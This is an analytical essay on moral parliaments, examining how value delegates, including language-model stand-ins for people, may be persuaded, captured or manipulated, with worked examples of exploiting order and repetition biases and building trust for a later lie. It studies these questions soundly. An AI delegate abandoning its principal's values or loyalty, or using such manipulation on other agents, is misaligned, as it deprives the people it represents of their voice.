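# Persuasion and manipulation among delegates who represent different values

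## Parliaments of value delegates

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which delegates for different moral views negotiate and then vote on what to do. Each view gets seats in proportion to its weight, which is either the probability that it is right or the number of people who hold it. Philosophers designed the parliament for a single person who does not know which moral theory is true, and writers on artificial intelligence later adopted it to combine the values of many people. In both uses, delegates are meant to represent their assigned views, but they may change one another's minds as they talk, and the designers wrote very little about what should happen then.

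### Moral uncertainty and the 2009 sketch

Deciding whether to eat meat when you are unsure if it is wrong is harder than deciding whether to carry an umbrella when you are unsure if it will rain, because rival moral theories disagree about what counts against an action. One simple policy is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) points out how badly this can go. Someone might be 90% sure of utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the most welfare, but divide that confidence evenly among ten versions of it. Each version then gets 9%, so if the remaining 10% goes to ethical egoism, which tells people to serve their own interests, the policy selects egoism.

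A more popular policy is to multiply the value each theory places on an option by the theory's probability, then add up the results. This takes the stakes into account, but it requires a common scale for comparing, say, a broken absolute prohibition with a loss of welfare. It also allows a theory with a tiny probability to determine the result if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

The parliament is an attempt to avoid both difficulties. Bostrom (2009) described it in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues, the parliament votes, and the person acts on the result. In Bostrom's example, someone assigns 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates can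 bargain for the few that matter a great deal to them and rather little to the egoists. The person therefore gives part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise lives selfishly. Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that is not fully specified.

Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into a procedure and applied it to a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. In a parliament of 100, the 40 humans-only delegates want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. The other 60 strongly oppose it, and the ten all-animals delegates also oppose the clams. No one strongly objects to the curry, though it is not the first choice of many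 delegates. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on it, but concede that the case lacks enough detail for a formal verdict.

### A lottery that never takes place

As the largest party, the 40 humans-only delegates may have little reason to give anything up under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. A big enough bloc has no need to bargain. If a view holds 51 of 100 seats, it wins every vote, and the other 49 delegates can't change the result.

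Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so 51 votes out of 100 give an option a 51% chance rather than a certain win. Every vote then matters to every party, and even a large party has a reason to offer terms to a small one, since each vote it wins over raises its option's chance by one percentage point.

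An actual lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a method Bostrom had already proposed. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the parliament then takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real legislature would soon see through the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that they don't know about it. A view's seats therefore determine how good a deal its delegates can demand while everyone believes in the lottery, and they also count in the final tally.

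### From one conscience to many people

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would follow these "extrapolated" wishes where they cohere and leave options open where they do not.

People may still disagree after idealisation, so some procedure has to weigh their wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, borrows Bostrom's parliament to do this. A minority that cares intensely about one issue, such as the protection of animals, could use most of its limited influence on that issue and prevail over a majority that hardly cares. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, traces the borrowing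 and explains that delegates for billions of people would negotiate and vote on what the AI will do, as if a lottery will decide the outcome. He objects to the leverage this gives people who want others to suffer, and he assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly in order to isolate that problem.

That assumption has begun to look like an engineering problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests steering AI agents with a simulated parliament of stakeholders who represent different values. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular people in a consensus-finding exercise. They define digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the collective procedure yields an outcome equivalent to the one it would reach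 if that person took part.

A value delegate, or delegate for short, is an agent that speaks and votes for one moral theory or one person's values. Its principal is the theory, person or group that it represents. Kira holds all of her theories herself, so if she hears a good argument for one, she can raise its probability and give it more seats. Unlike a theory, a person has opinions about her delegate, and she may well think that it has stopped speaking for her.

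### Bargaining and deliberation

Delegates who bargain reach a decision through trades and concessions while their values stay fixed, whereas delegates who deliberate exchange reasons that may change what they believe or value. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) uses this contrast to compare political theories. On one view, politics is a way to combine people's existing preferences into a compromise. On the other, which Elster associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, public debate should change the preferences themselves, ideally until everyone agrees.

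Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, finds the same division between two families of theory. Rational choice theorists treat preferences as stable and formed outside the decision process, while deliberative theorists think the process can change them. Landwehr wants a concept of preference that fits both, since real decisions often mix the two activities. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, goes further and argues that democratic deliberation need not exclude negotiation, or even bargaining. The border between deliberation and negotiation is therefore disputed, but for a parliament of delegates, one part of it is whether a delegate's aims change during the proceedings.

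A delegate has undergone a value shift if its ultimate aim has changed. A changed vote is not enough. Suppose one of Kira's no-pork delegates learns that the pie is actually full of mushrooms and votes for it. The delegate has corrected a factual belief, but its aim has not changed. Now suppose a humans-only delegate convinces it that eating pigs was never wrong. It then votes for a pie that contains pork, and the rule against pork has lost one of its 20 delegates even though Kira is exactly as confident in that rule as before.

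### What the models hold fixed

Newberry and Ord list things that delegates may do before a vote: trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree with others to back a compromise. The list does not include persuading another delegate to give up its theory. Newberry and Ord do write hopefully of "intertheoretic dialogue", and delegates could perhaps persuade each other informally, but the procedure does not depend on it.

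The mathematical versions leave even less room. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat the theories as players in a bargaining problem. Each theory *i* comes with a function *u*ᵢ that scores the options, a probability *p*ᵢ, and a score *d*ᵢ that stands for the result if the talks fail. The solution is the option that maximises the product

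(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

Each bracket measures what one theory gains from agreement, and a higher probability gives that gain more weight. The scoring functions are inputs that the bargaining does not change.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explains the same approach in everyday terms and stipulates sub-agents who are each "fully committed to a moral theory". Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is working software that helps donors divide money among charitable projects. It turns each worldview into scores for things like how much animals matter or how much risk is acceptable, then applies whichever aggregation method the user picks. The choice of method makes a large difference to the recommendation. The delegates do not communicate with each other.

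A rare exception is a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One participant noticed that everybody had been assuming delegates with fixed "personalities", meaning fixed scoring functions. He proposed that two delegates might each agree to adjust their values slightly if the other did the same, and go back to their original values after the vote. He called this a kind of persuasion, though the delegates are really trading changes in their values instead of votes. Another participant answered that designers should keep persuasion out. He thought that importing framing, pleading, ingratiation, defamation and deceit from human parliaments would only obstruct clear reasoning about what to do when one is unsure which theory is right.

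That answer seems correct for Kira's problem, because her theories are given and she gains nothing by imagining that one of them is persuasive. It is less convincing when the principals are people, because people learn from each other, and a body in which no one can learn anything about values loses that benefit. Yudkowsky included the phrase about growing up together because he thought that a model of humanity's wishes should include the effects of human contact. He added that some of the ways in which ideas spread may not be worth including, but did not specify which. The answer is also difficult to apply in practice, because a delegate built from a language model reads what the other delegates write to it, and so is exposed to their arguments whether or not the rules provide for persuasion.

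### Twenty converts

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 delegates, view A has 30 delegates, B has 45 and C has 25. Every delegate votes for their own view's favourite option and nobody makes deals, so B's option wins. If A's advocates convert 20 of B's delegates before the vote, A has 50 delegates, B has 25 and C still has 25.

Under plurality voting, the winner changes from B to A. Eight converts would have been enough, because A would then lead B by 38 to 37. Under a real lottery, A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 50% and B's falls from 45% to 25%. Under the imagined lottery, A benefits twice, because it bargains from a stronger position and then wins the count.

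Replacing voting with the bargaining formula doesn't help either, if the converts' weight moves to their new view. Suppose the three views are dividing a budget, each cares only about the size of its own share, and each gets nothing if the talks fail. The formula then maximises the product of the three shares, each raised to the power of its view's weight. This product is largest when the ratio of weight to share is the same for all three views, which means that each view's share equals its weight. A's share of the budget therefore rises from 30% to 50%.

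None of B's principals has changed their mind. If B is a moral theory that somebody considered 45% likely, she still does. If B is the outlook of 45 people in a population of 100, all 45 still hold it, but only 25 delegates now speak for them.

A could have won the same vote by trading, for instance by promising to support C on a later motion in exchange for C's 25 votes, which would have given it a 55 to 45 majority. B would still have lost, but C would have received something for its votes, and B would have kept its 45 delegates and had just as much to offer on the next motion. The converts got nothing for B in return, and they will vote against it next time too unless they change their minds again. The imagined lottery protects small parties by giving others a reason to bargain for their votes, but it doesn't protect them against an opponent who can get those votes without offering anything.

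The count of 50 to 25 to 25 doesn't show whether A did anything wrong. The 20 delegates may have heard an argument that B's principals would have found just as convincing. By the standard of Jarrett and colleagues, a delegate that changes its vote when its principal would have done the same is still representing that principal, and one that stood firm would be failing to. Or the switch may have been capture, meaning that A gained the votes through its advocates' skill and not through reasons that B's principals would accept. Whether A's gain is legitimate depends on what happened in the conversation between A's advocates and those 20 delegates.

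## What can change when a delegate is persuaded

The 20 delegates who switched from B to A may have changed in different ways. An argument can correct a delegate's factual belief, help it see what its values imply, change those values, or weaken its loyalty to its principal. Any of these can change its vote, but only the third is a value shift.

### Four changes behind one vote

A factual correction can reverse a delegate's vote without changing its values. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagined two bills, "cows are people" and "we shouldn't eat people". A delegate who opposes eating humans but likes beef supports the second bill if it expects the first to fail. If it expects the first to pass, it opposes the second, which would then forbid eating beef as well.

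Clarification gives a delegate a better idea of what its aim requires, without changing the aim or adding new facts. Suppose one of Kira's no-pork delegates has always accepted desserts set with pig gelatine, knowing what gelatine is. Another delegate asks why eating pork is wrong, and the first answers that pigs are not there for people to use as food. That reason also applies to gelatine, so the delegate starts voting against the desserts.

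A delegate who speaks for a farmer could undergo a value shift. The farmer wants her valley to stay farmland because her family's way of life matters to her more than almost anything else. After a long debate with a conservationist's delegate, her delegate comes to care about wild land for its own sake and votes to let the valley return to forest, knowing what this will do to the farm.

Persuasion can also change a delegate's loyalty without changing its opinion of farms or forests. Suppose someone convinces the farmer's delegate that a member of an assembly owes its vote to everyone affected by the decision. The delegate still knows what the farmer wants, and may even agree with her, but it votes for the forest because more people would benefit.

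A delegate's values can also change while its loyalty stays the same. A lawyer who comes to believe that a client is guilty may continue to defend the client, and a delegate might likewise lose an argument about farming and still vote as the farmer would. How much damage persuasion can do therefore depends on whether the delegate votes the farmer's way because it shares her values or because it has agreed to serve her.

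The borders between these changes are not always clear. In *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, Pettit (2024) observes that people who reason together can disagree about whether a consideration is true, how much it weighs, or whether it is relevant. In his example, people on a beach form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. They may disagree about who is tallest, or about whether height matters more than experience for the person at the front. Both disagreements are about how best to save the swimmer, which they all want to do. Delegates in a moral parliament have no such common goal. If two of them disagree about how much a pig's suffering weighs against a diner's pleasure, they may have nothing further to appeal to, and whichever gives way has probably undergone a value shift.

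Whether a persuaded delegate has kept their theory or left it also depends on how the theory is defined. In Kira's parliament, 30 delegates count pigs but not clams, so they favour the linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord describe their view as one on which the welfare of molluscs is negligible. Suppose these delegates see good evidence that clams suffer. If they ignored clams because they thought clams felt almost nothing, they have corrected a factual belief and should switch to the curry. If their theory excludes molluscs on principle, the evidence is irrelevant, and a delegate who switches has defected to the view that counts all animals. Newberry and Ord's description fits either reading. If all 30 switch, the number of delegates whose theories permit the curry rises from 30 to 60 in either case.

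### Whether a converted delegate still represents anyone

A delegate who represents a moral theory can correct its factual beliefs and clarify what the theory implies, but it can't change its values and still do its job. A theory such as utilitarianism is a fixed set of claims, which don't change when a delegate loses a debate. A delegate who stops accepting those claims no longer represents the theory, even if it keeps its seat.

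Political theory has a precedent for representing something that, like a moral theory, can't change its mind and tell its representative so. *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) finds it in Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. Burke thought that members of Parliament represented broad interests such as trade and agriculture, which he treated as real apart from the people they affected. Birmingham elected no members, but on his account it was still represented, because Bristol elected members and shared its trading interest.

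The farmer herself might listen to the conservationist and decide that the valley should be forest after all. A delegate that couldn't change its position in the same way would represent her only as she was when it was appointed, which would be an error by the standard of Jarrett and colleagues.

Copying a person's capacity to change is harder than copying her opinions. The designer has to predict which arguments would persuade her, which may depend on the order in which she hears them and how long she has to think. If she is easily flattered, an accurate copy will be too. A delegate's values can therefore shift while it still represents her, if hers would have shifted in the same way. That doesn't show the change was good, and whether her approval would show it is a separate question.

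### Instructions and judgement

Political theorists have long disagreed about how much freedom a representative should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that they call a representative a "delegate" if they simply follow their constituents' expressed preferences, and a "trustee" if they follow their own understanding of the best course of action. This report uses "delegate" more broadly, and a value delegate could be built to act in either way.

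The classic defence of the trustee is Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. His colleague had told the voters that his own will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke replied that this would be harmless if government were a matter of will, but government is a matter of reason and judgement. He asked what sort of reason it is in which "the determination precedes the discussion", and in which those who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He said that he owed the voters his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

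This is a good objection to binding instructions in a moral parliament. A delegate who must vote as instructed can't act on anything it learns in the debate, so the farmer would have to foresee every relevant argument. But Burke thought Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and that members should disregard local opinion when it was plainly opposed to the good of the whole. A moral parliament is designed to be such a congress. Its members disagree about what the good of the whole is, so a delegate who followed Burke's advice and set aside the farmer's values would end up serving somebody else's, which is the change of loyalty that lost the farmer her vote.

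Pitkin declined to choose between the two models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted citizens to protect both the representative's freedom to decide and their own power to judge the representative. They would judge a representative who disobeyed them by the reasons the representative gave. The farmer's delegate could then vote for the forest, but it would have to explain its vote to the farmer. Pitkin relies on the idea that constituents have objective interests, but by the encyclopedia's account she never adequately says how to identify them. That problem is worse in a moral parliament, where the delegates may be arguing about what the farmer's values require.

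*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes "gyroscopic" representation, a model closer to what a designer would probably build. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge, 2005) explains that voters choose a representative whose convictions already point in the direction they want, and then don't need to control that representative at all. The voters change what the legislature does without changing what the representative wants. Unlike Burke's trustee, a gyroscopic representative need not be wiser than the voters or care about the whole nation. Someone who always votes for benefits to a single group would qualify.

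A delegate who believes in its theory or shares the farmer's values would fit this description well. But the arrangement depends on the delegate's convictions staying the same. Mansbridge wants voters to have good information when they first choose a representative and an easy way to remove that representative later, though she argues that after an excellent first choice they may never want to. She also wants representatives and constituents to keep explaining themselves to each other between elections. These safeguards matter more in an assembly whose members spend the session trying to change each other's convictions. A theory can't choose, question or remove its delegate, so someone else would have to use the safeguards for it.

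### Why delegates would not pay for moral evidence

Kira can also change the balance of seats from outside by learning more about ethics, though, oddly, her delegates have no reason to want her to.

Consider a simpler Kira who gives 20% to the rule against pork and 80% to humans-only utilitarianism. She could spend a month studying the best case for the rule. She thinks the case has a 60% chance of holding up if the rule is correct, and a 10% chance if it is not. The overall chance that it holds up is therefore

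0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

If it holds up, the probability of the rule becomes 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 60%. If it fails, the probability becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%.

| Result of the study | Chance | Seats for the rule | Seats for utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case holds up | 20% | 60 | 40 |
| The case fails | 80% | 10 | 90 |
| Average over both results | | 20 | 80 |

The average equals the number of seats each side has now, whatever numbers Kira started with. If she could predict that studying would make her more confident on average, she would already have grounds for more confidence and should revise her probabilities at once. This principle is usually called conservation of expected evidence.

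The delegates for the rule want Kira not to eat pork. They believe that a lottery will decide, so if nobody makes a deal, they have a 20% chance of success and the utilitarians have an 80% chance, with or without the study. Neither side would give up anything for the study, and both will oppose it if it uses time or money that they want for something else. Other voting rules can make them care about the study, but for the wrong reason. Under plurality voting, the rule's delegates lose now and would win with 60 seats, so they would favour the study and the utilitarians would resist it, however much Kira stood to learn.

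Kira wants to do what is right, whichever theory turns out to be correct. Without the study, she follows the more probable theory, eats the pie and has an 80% chance of acting rightly. With it, she avoids pork if the case holds up, which is right with probability 60%, and eats the pie if the case fails, which is right with probability 90%. Her overall chance of acting rightly is then

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84

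The study is worth four percentage points to Kira because it can change what she does. (This assumes the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If one were so much worse that no result would change her choice, the study would be worth nothing.) A delegate gets no such benefit, because it judges every outcome by its own theory, which the study can't change. If the case fails and Kira eats the pie with a clearer conscience, the rule's delegates judge that outcome only by the fact that she is eating pork.

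Newberry and Ord avoid the problem by taking the person's probabilities as given. They write that it is as if the parliament appears in the middle of a session, when a decision comes up. Kira could then decide about the study by some other method. But she could spend the month helping people instead of reading, so that decision is a moral one too. Newberry and Ord concede that if the parliament is the right approach, it may be right to use it for every decision.

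One fix is to have each delegate make predictions as if its own theory were correct. The rule's delegates give the case a 60% chance of holding up and expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 seats. The utilitarians give it a 10% chance and expect 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. Both sides now favour the study. They still can't claim victory whatever it finds, because the rule's delegates accept that they would lose seats if the case failed. They only think failure is less likely than Kira does. But the two sides' expectations add up to 125 seats in a parliament of 100, so together they may give up more for the study than it is worth to her.

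Kira can't expect a study to raise her confidence in the rule. But if converted delegates take their seats with them, we can expect a view with gifted advocates to gain seats from every debate, whether or not it is correct.

### Temporary values and sealed reasoning

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* proposed letting delegates adjust their scoring functions and change them back after the vote, in an attempt to take account of how strongly they care. In its example, there are two bills and two delegates, each of whom cares a lot about one bill and only slightly about the other. Both delegates want to change their scores as little as possible, so each adjusts them until it slightly prefers the other delegate's option on the bill it cares less about. If a delegate prefers its own option by ten points on one bill and by one point on the other, a change of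 just over one point is enough to reverse the weaker preference.

He expected that any change that was not ad hoc would also affect a delegate's scores on other matters, and he worried about slippery slopes. The changes would not be binding, and a delegate could change again in its next exchange. A farmer's delegate who agreed to like woodland slightly more for the sake of one deal would take that preference into the next negotiation. After several deals, it might vote for something the farmer would never have accepted in a trade, and returning to its old values would not undo the vote. He also remarked that all the scoring functions ultimately belong to the same person, which is true of Kira's theories but not of the farmer and the conservationist.

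The participant who wanted to keep persuasion out thought that each delegate should do the hard work of figuring out what its theory implies, and that the parliament should only combine the results. The fewer ways delegates have to influence one another, the more of that work stays inside each delegate. He was wary even of arrangements that would be easier to formalise than persuasion, such as agreements to reallocate computing resources or to share the risk of losing influence when the person's probabilities change. He saw no reason to include them in a theory of how to act on given probabilities. (Sharing that risk might make delegates less nervous about Kira's study, but it would not make them willing to pay for it.) Another participant suggested going further and replacing each delegate's intelligence with a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals to accept.

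Isolating each delegate's reasoning prevents other delegates from changing its values or loyalty. This would do no harm if every delegate already knew all the relevant facts and everything its theory implied, but no delegate that could actually be built will know all this. The no-pork delegate noticed the problem with gelatine only because someone asked it an awkward question, and the questioner may well have been an opponent hoping to make the rule look absurd. Banning such questions would protect the delegate's values but leave it mistaken about what they require. Allowing them is also risky, because a delegate who discovers that its reason for avoiding pork also covers gelatine may decide that the reason was never a good one.

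## Manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason

If delegates may question each other, somebody has to distinguish the awkward question about gelatine from influence that the rules should forbid. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the listener can assess and that the speaker thinks are good. Philosophers usually describe manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Most people object to it, but there is no agreement on what it is. A popular view is that a manipulator bypasses or undermines the listener's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several versions of this view and tests them on an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He might instead charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement.

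### Influence that skips deliberation

In the most literal version of this view, a manipulator changes what people do without involving their reasoning at all. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, a message too brief to notice would make viewers buy a drink they had never thought about. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) discusses a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They make her love her work and remove whatever values had held her back.

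These are clear cases of manipulation, but if bypassing reason means this, very little else counts as manipulation. Irving's tactics all leave Tonya thinking about what to do. If she gives in because he will sulk otherwise, she has considered the sulking and decided to avoid it.

The nearest equivalent for a delegate would be someone rewriting its scoring function directly. The rules should forbid that, and can do so without restricting debate. But A's advocates converted 20 of B's delegates by talking. Whatever the advocates said, the 20 listened and drew conclusions, so on the literal version nobody manipulated them.

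### Hidden influence

In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed a looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the targets aren't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Misdirection fits this definition well, as does gaslighting, in which a manipulator makes someone distrust their own judgement. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

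Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) points out that a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. It adds that people complain about obviously manipulative advertisements, which would make no sense if manipulation were hidden by definition. A defender of the view could reply that the obvious cases are really coercion, or that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But few people would call it coercion when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, and the teenager doesn't hide the intention either.

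Delegates in a parliament rarely have secret intentions of this sort, because everyone knows that A's advocates want votes for A, but their methods might still be hidden. The best example of hidden influence in the design is Newberry and Ord's imagined lottery, which changes how the delegates bargain only because they don't know it will never take place. If the delegates were real agents, the designer would be manipulating all of them on this definition. Yet the lottery doesn't change their values, it protects small parties, and it seems fairly harmless, so hiding an influence is probably not enough to make it objectionable.

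### Vivid warnings and the Golden Rule

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One natural reading is that a manipulator introduces something non-rational into the target's deliberation. This explains why manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion. It also covers guilt trips that the target can recognize, since Raz's account doesn't depend on secrecy.

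Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples of non-rational influence that hardly anyone would call manipulation. A photograph of a smoker's lungs may be an acceptable warning even if it tells a smoker nothing new. The Golden Rule appeals partly to feeling, since it asks people to imagine how they would feel if somebody did to them what they are about to do. People also dress up for job interviews, though one good suit is poor evidence of how someone works.

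An obvious way to repair the definition is to count some feelings as rational. Jongepier and Klenk observe that anger at an injustice can be a correct response to it, and a person who felt nothing might have missed something important. But we then need to know which appeals to feeling are rational and which are manipulative, which is more or less what the definition was supposed to settle.

Moral argument depends heavily on such appeals, so a parliament can't simply ban them. Suppose one of Kira's all-animals delegates shows the humans-only delegates a film of pigs in a slaughterhouse. They already know everything in it, but it upsets some of them, and they start to care about pigs for the pigs' own sake. The film may have worked like the photograph of the lungs, by making them take seriously something they knew but had ignored. Or it may have worked like Irving's guilt trip, by producing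 a feeling that the facts didn't justify. Both are manipulation under the definition by non-rational influence.

### Speaking first and speaking often

Some manipulators create the state of mind they need. In one of Gorin's examples, officials frighten the public before introducing a bill that they present as a security measure. Others exploit an existing weakness. For example, a doctor who knows that "10% of patients die" puts people off more than "90% survive" can influence a patient's decision by choosing between the two, without saying anything false.

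An advocate could use a delegate's biases in a similar way. Suppose a delegate gives full weight to the first argument it hears and half weight to any later one. It hears two equally good arguments, one for keeping the valley as farmland and one for letting it return to forest. If each argument deserves a weight of 4, farmland wins 4 to 2 when its advocate speaks first and loses 4 to 2 when its advocate speaks second.

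Another delegate might mistake repetition for new evidence. Suppose it thinks the chance that clams suffer is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and then hears about an experiment whose result was twice as likely if clams suffer as if they don't. Its odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%, and stay there however often anyone mentions the experiment. If it treats each mention as a new experiment, its odds double every time and reach 8 to 1, or 89%, after three mentions. An advocate for the clams who understands this can raise the delegate's estimate by 22 percentage points by repeating a true statement twice.

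In both cases the delegate listens and reasons, so the advocates don't literally bypass its reason. But their influence is non-rational, and it is also hidden if the delegate doesn't know about its bias. An advocate might protest that somebody has to speak first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer to this kind of excuse. A man is traveling to a job interview on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. If he uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, he can't defend himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

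Using a bias doesn't always lead the listener further from good reasons. Gorin imagines a doctor who frames a choice so that a severely depressed patient can make the decision that fits her considered judgement. Similarly, an advocate who had to speak second might repeat an argument just often enough to cancel the other side's advantage from speaking first. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong. If he is right, a rule against exploiting biases would sometimes forbid a delegate from correcting the damage done by another bias.

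### Delegates without biases

Newberry and Ord's delegates are imaginary, so a designer can stipulate that they reason perfectly. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts leave out how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. An idealised parliament has the opposite problem, because its members may not fall short at all. They would reach the same verdict whatever the order of the arguments, count each experiment only once, and be moved by feelings only when the facts justified it. If manipulation has to bypass reason or exploit a flaw in it, almost nothing these delegates said to each other could be manipulation.

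One of Gorin's cases suggests that manipulation need not bypass or undermine reason. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends the time giving you sensible advice, making true claims that are easy to check, and criticising people who lie. He then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout and had good grounds to trust him. Yet if you later read about the plan in his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you for two months.

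A delegate could do the same over a long session and save its one lie for the vote on the valley. Perfect reasoning wouldn't protect the others, because their evidence would support trusting that delegate. It also wouldn't protect them from a speaker who gives sound arguments but holds back facts they would want to know. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) calls this rational manipulation.

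If the designer also gave every delegate all the facts, including facts about the others' plans, neither trick would work. The delegates could still disagree about ultimate values and try to change each other's, as the all-animals delegate did with the film. If they make no errors of fact or logic, whether this could be manipulation depends on whether a value can itself be a mistake.

### Using reason badly

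Several philosophers have concluded that manipulators often use people's reason instead of bypassing it. In Gorin's main election example, a presidential candidate, Jones, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He doubts that God exists, but he quotes Scripture whenever he defends his policies. His plan relies on the voters' ability to reason. They want a president who shares their faith, and because he appears to share it, they infer that they have a reason to vote for him.

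Gorin used this case to show that manipulation need not bypass reason. In 2018 he defined manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jones chooses what to say by what will move his audience, and he would quote a different book to different voters. The philosopher Claudia Mills had already written that a manipulator judges arguments by how well they work and not by how good they are, but she thought this meant passing off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin noticed that a good reason may work just as well. He imagines a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. Her voters don't care about it, so she adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she has manipulated her voters even if those policies are right and people vote for her because of them.

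Gorin's account counts a lot of ordinary advocacy as manipulation, because delegates are there to win votes and will often choose an argument because it works. Suppose the delegate who asked about gelatine only wanted to make the rule against pork look absurd, and would have been just as happy with a silly question that had the same effect. On this account the question was manipulative, even though it helped the other delegate understand its own rule. By contrast, a fanatic who sincerely believes all of its own terrible arguments isn't manipulating anyone. B could lose 20 delegates to such a fanatic and have no complaint about manipulation, though B might well have one about capture.

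Jason Hanna's account focuses more on what happens to the listener. He suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. By this standard, the photograph of the lungs is acceptable if it makes the smoker weigh the risk more accurately. The gelatine question is also acceptable, but exploiting a delegate's trouble with repetition is not. Hanna's formula doesn't cover the man who spent two months earning your trust, because he used only advice and arguments. It also needs a definition of worse deliberation.

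Massimo Renzo holds, in a 2025 formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a manipulator intentionally exploits our capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine our efforts to respond to them. The victim then does something she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) sets out an earlier version of this view. Hitting someone on the head also stops her from acting on her reasons, but it isn't manipulation, because it doesn't make use of her deliberation. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends by pretending to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, so that they decide for themselves to paint it. A manipulator gives people apparent reasons that don't match their real ones, so the harder they try to do what they have reason to do, the further they go wrong. This applies especially to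 an idealised delegate, because a perfect reasoner follows misleading evidence to its conclusion, while a careless one might not get that far.

Sarah Buss has objected that a manipulated choice is still the person's own, because she would have chosen the same way if natural events had produced the same evidence. Renzo accepts this. In his example, Al gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she tries to kill Clint. On his view, she exercises her agency just as fully as if an optical illusion had misled her, but Al has wronged her and owes it to her to bear the costs. Someone who manipulates a customer into buying needlessly expensive insurance must likewise compensate the customer for the extra expense. In a parliament, A would similarly have to give up votes it gained by manipulation, but could keep those it gained through an honest mistake.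 B is equally short of votes in both cases, so a chair couldn't tell from the count whether A should give them up.

Renzo's 2021 account covers confusing people about what their values require, but not implanting new values in them, as when a militia brainwashes a child soldier. He admits that the line between the two can be elusive. In a parliament, the account therefore applies best to delegates who make mistakes about facts or about what their own theories imply. It applies less well to delegates whose values shift, because that is closer to having new values implanted.

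### Whose reasons count

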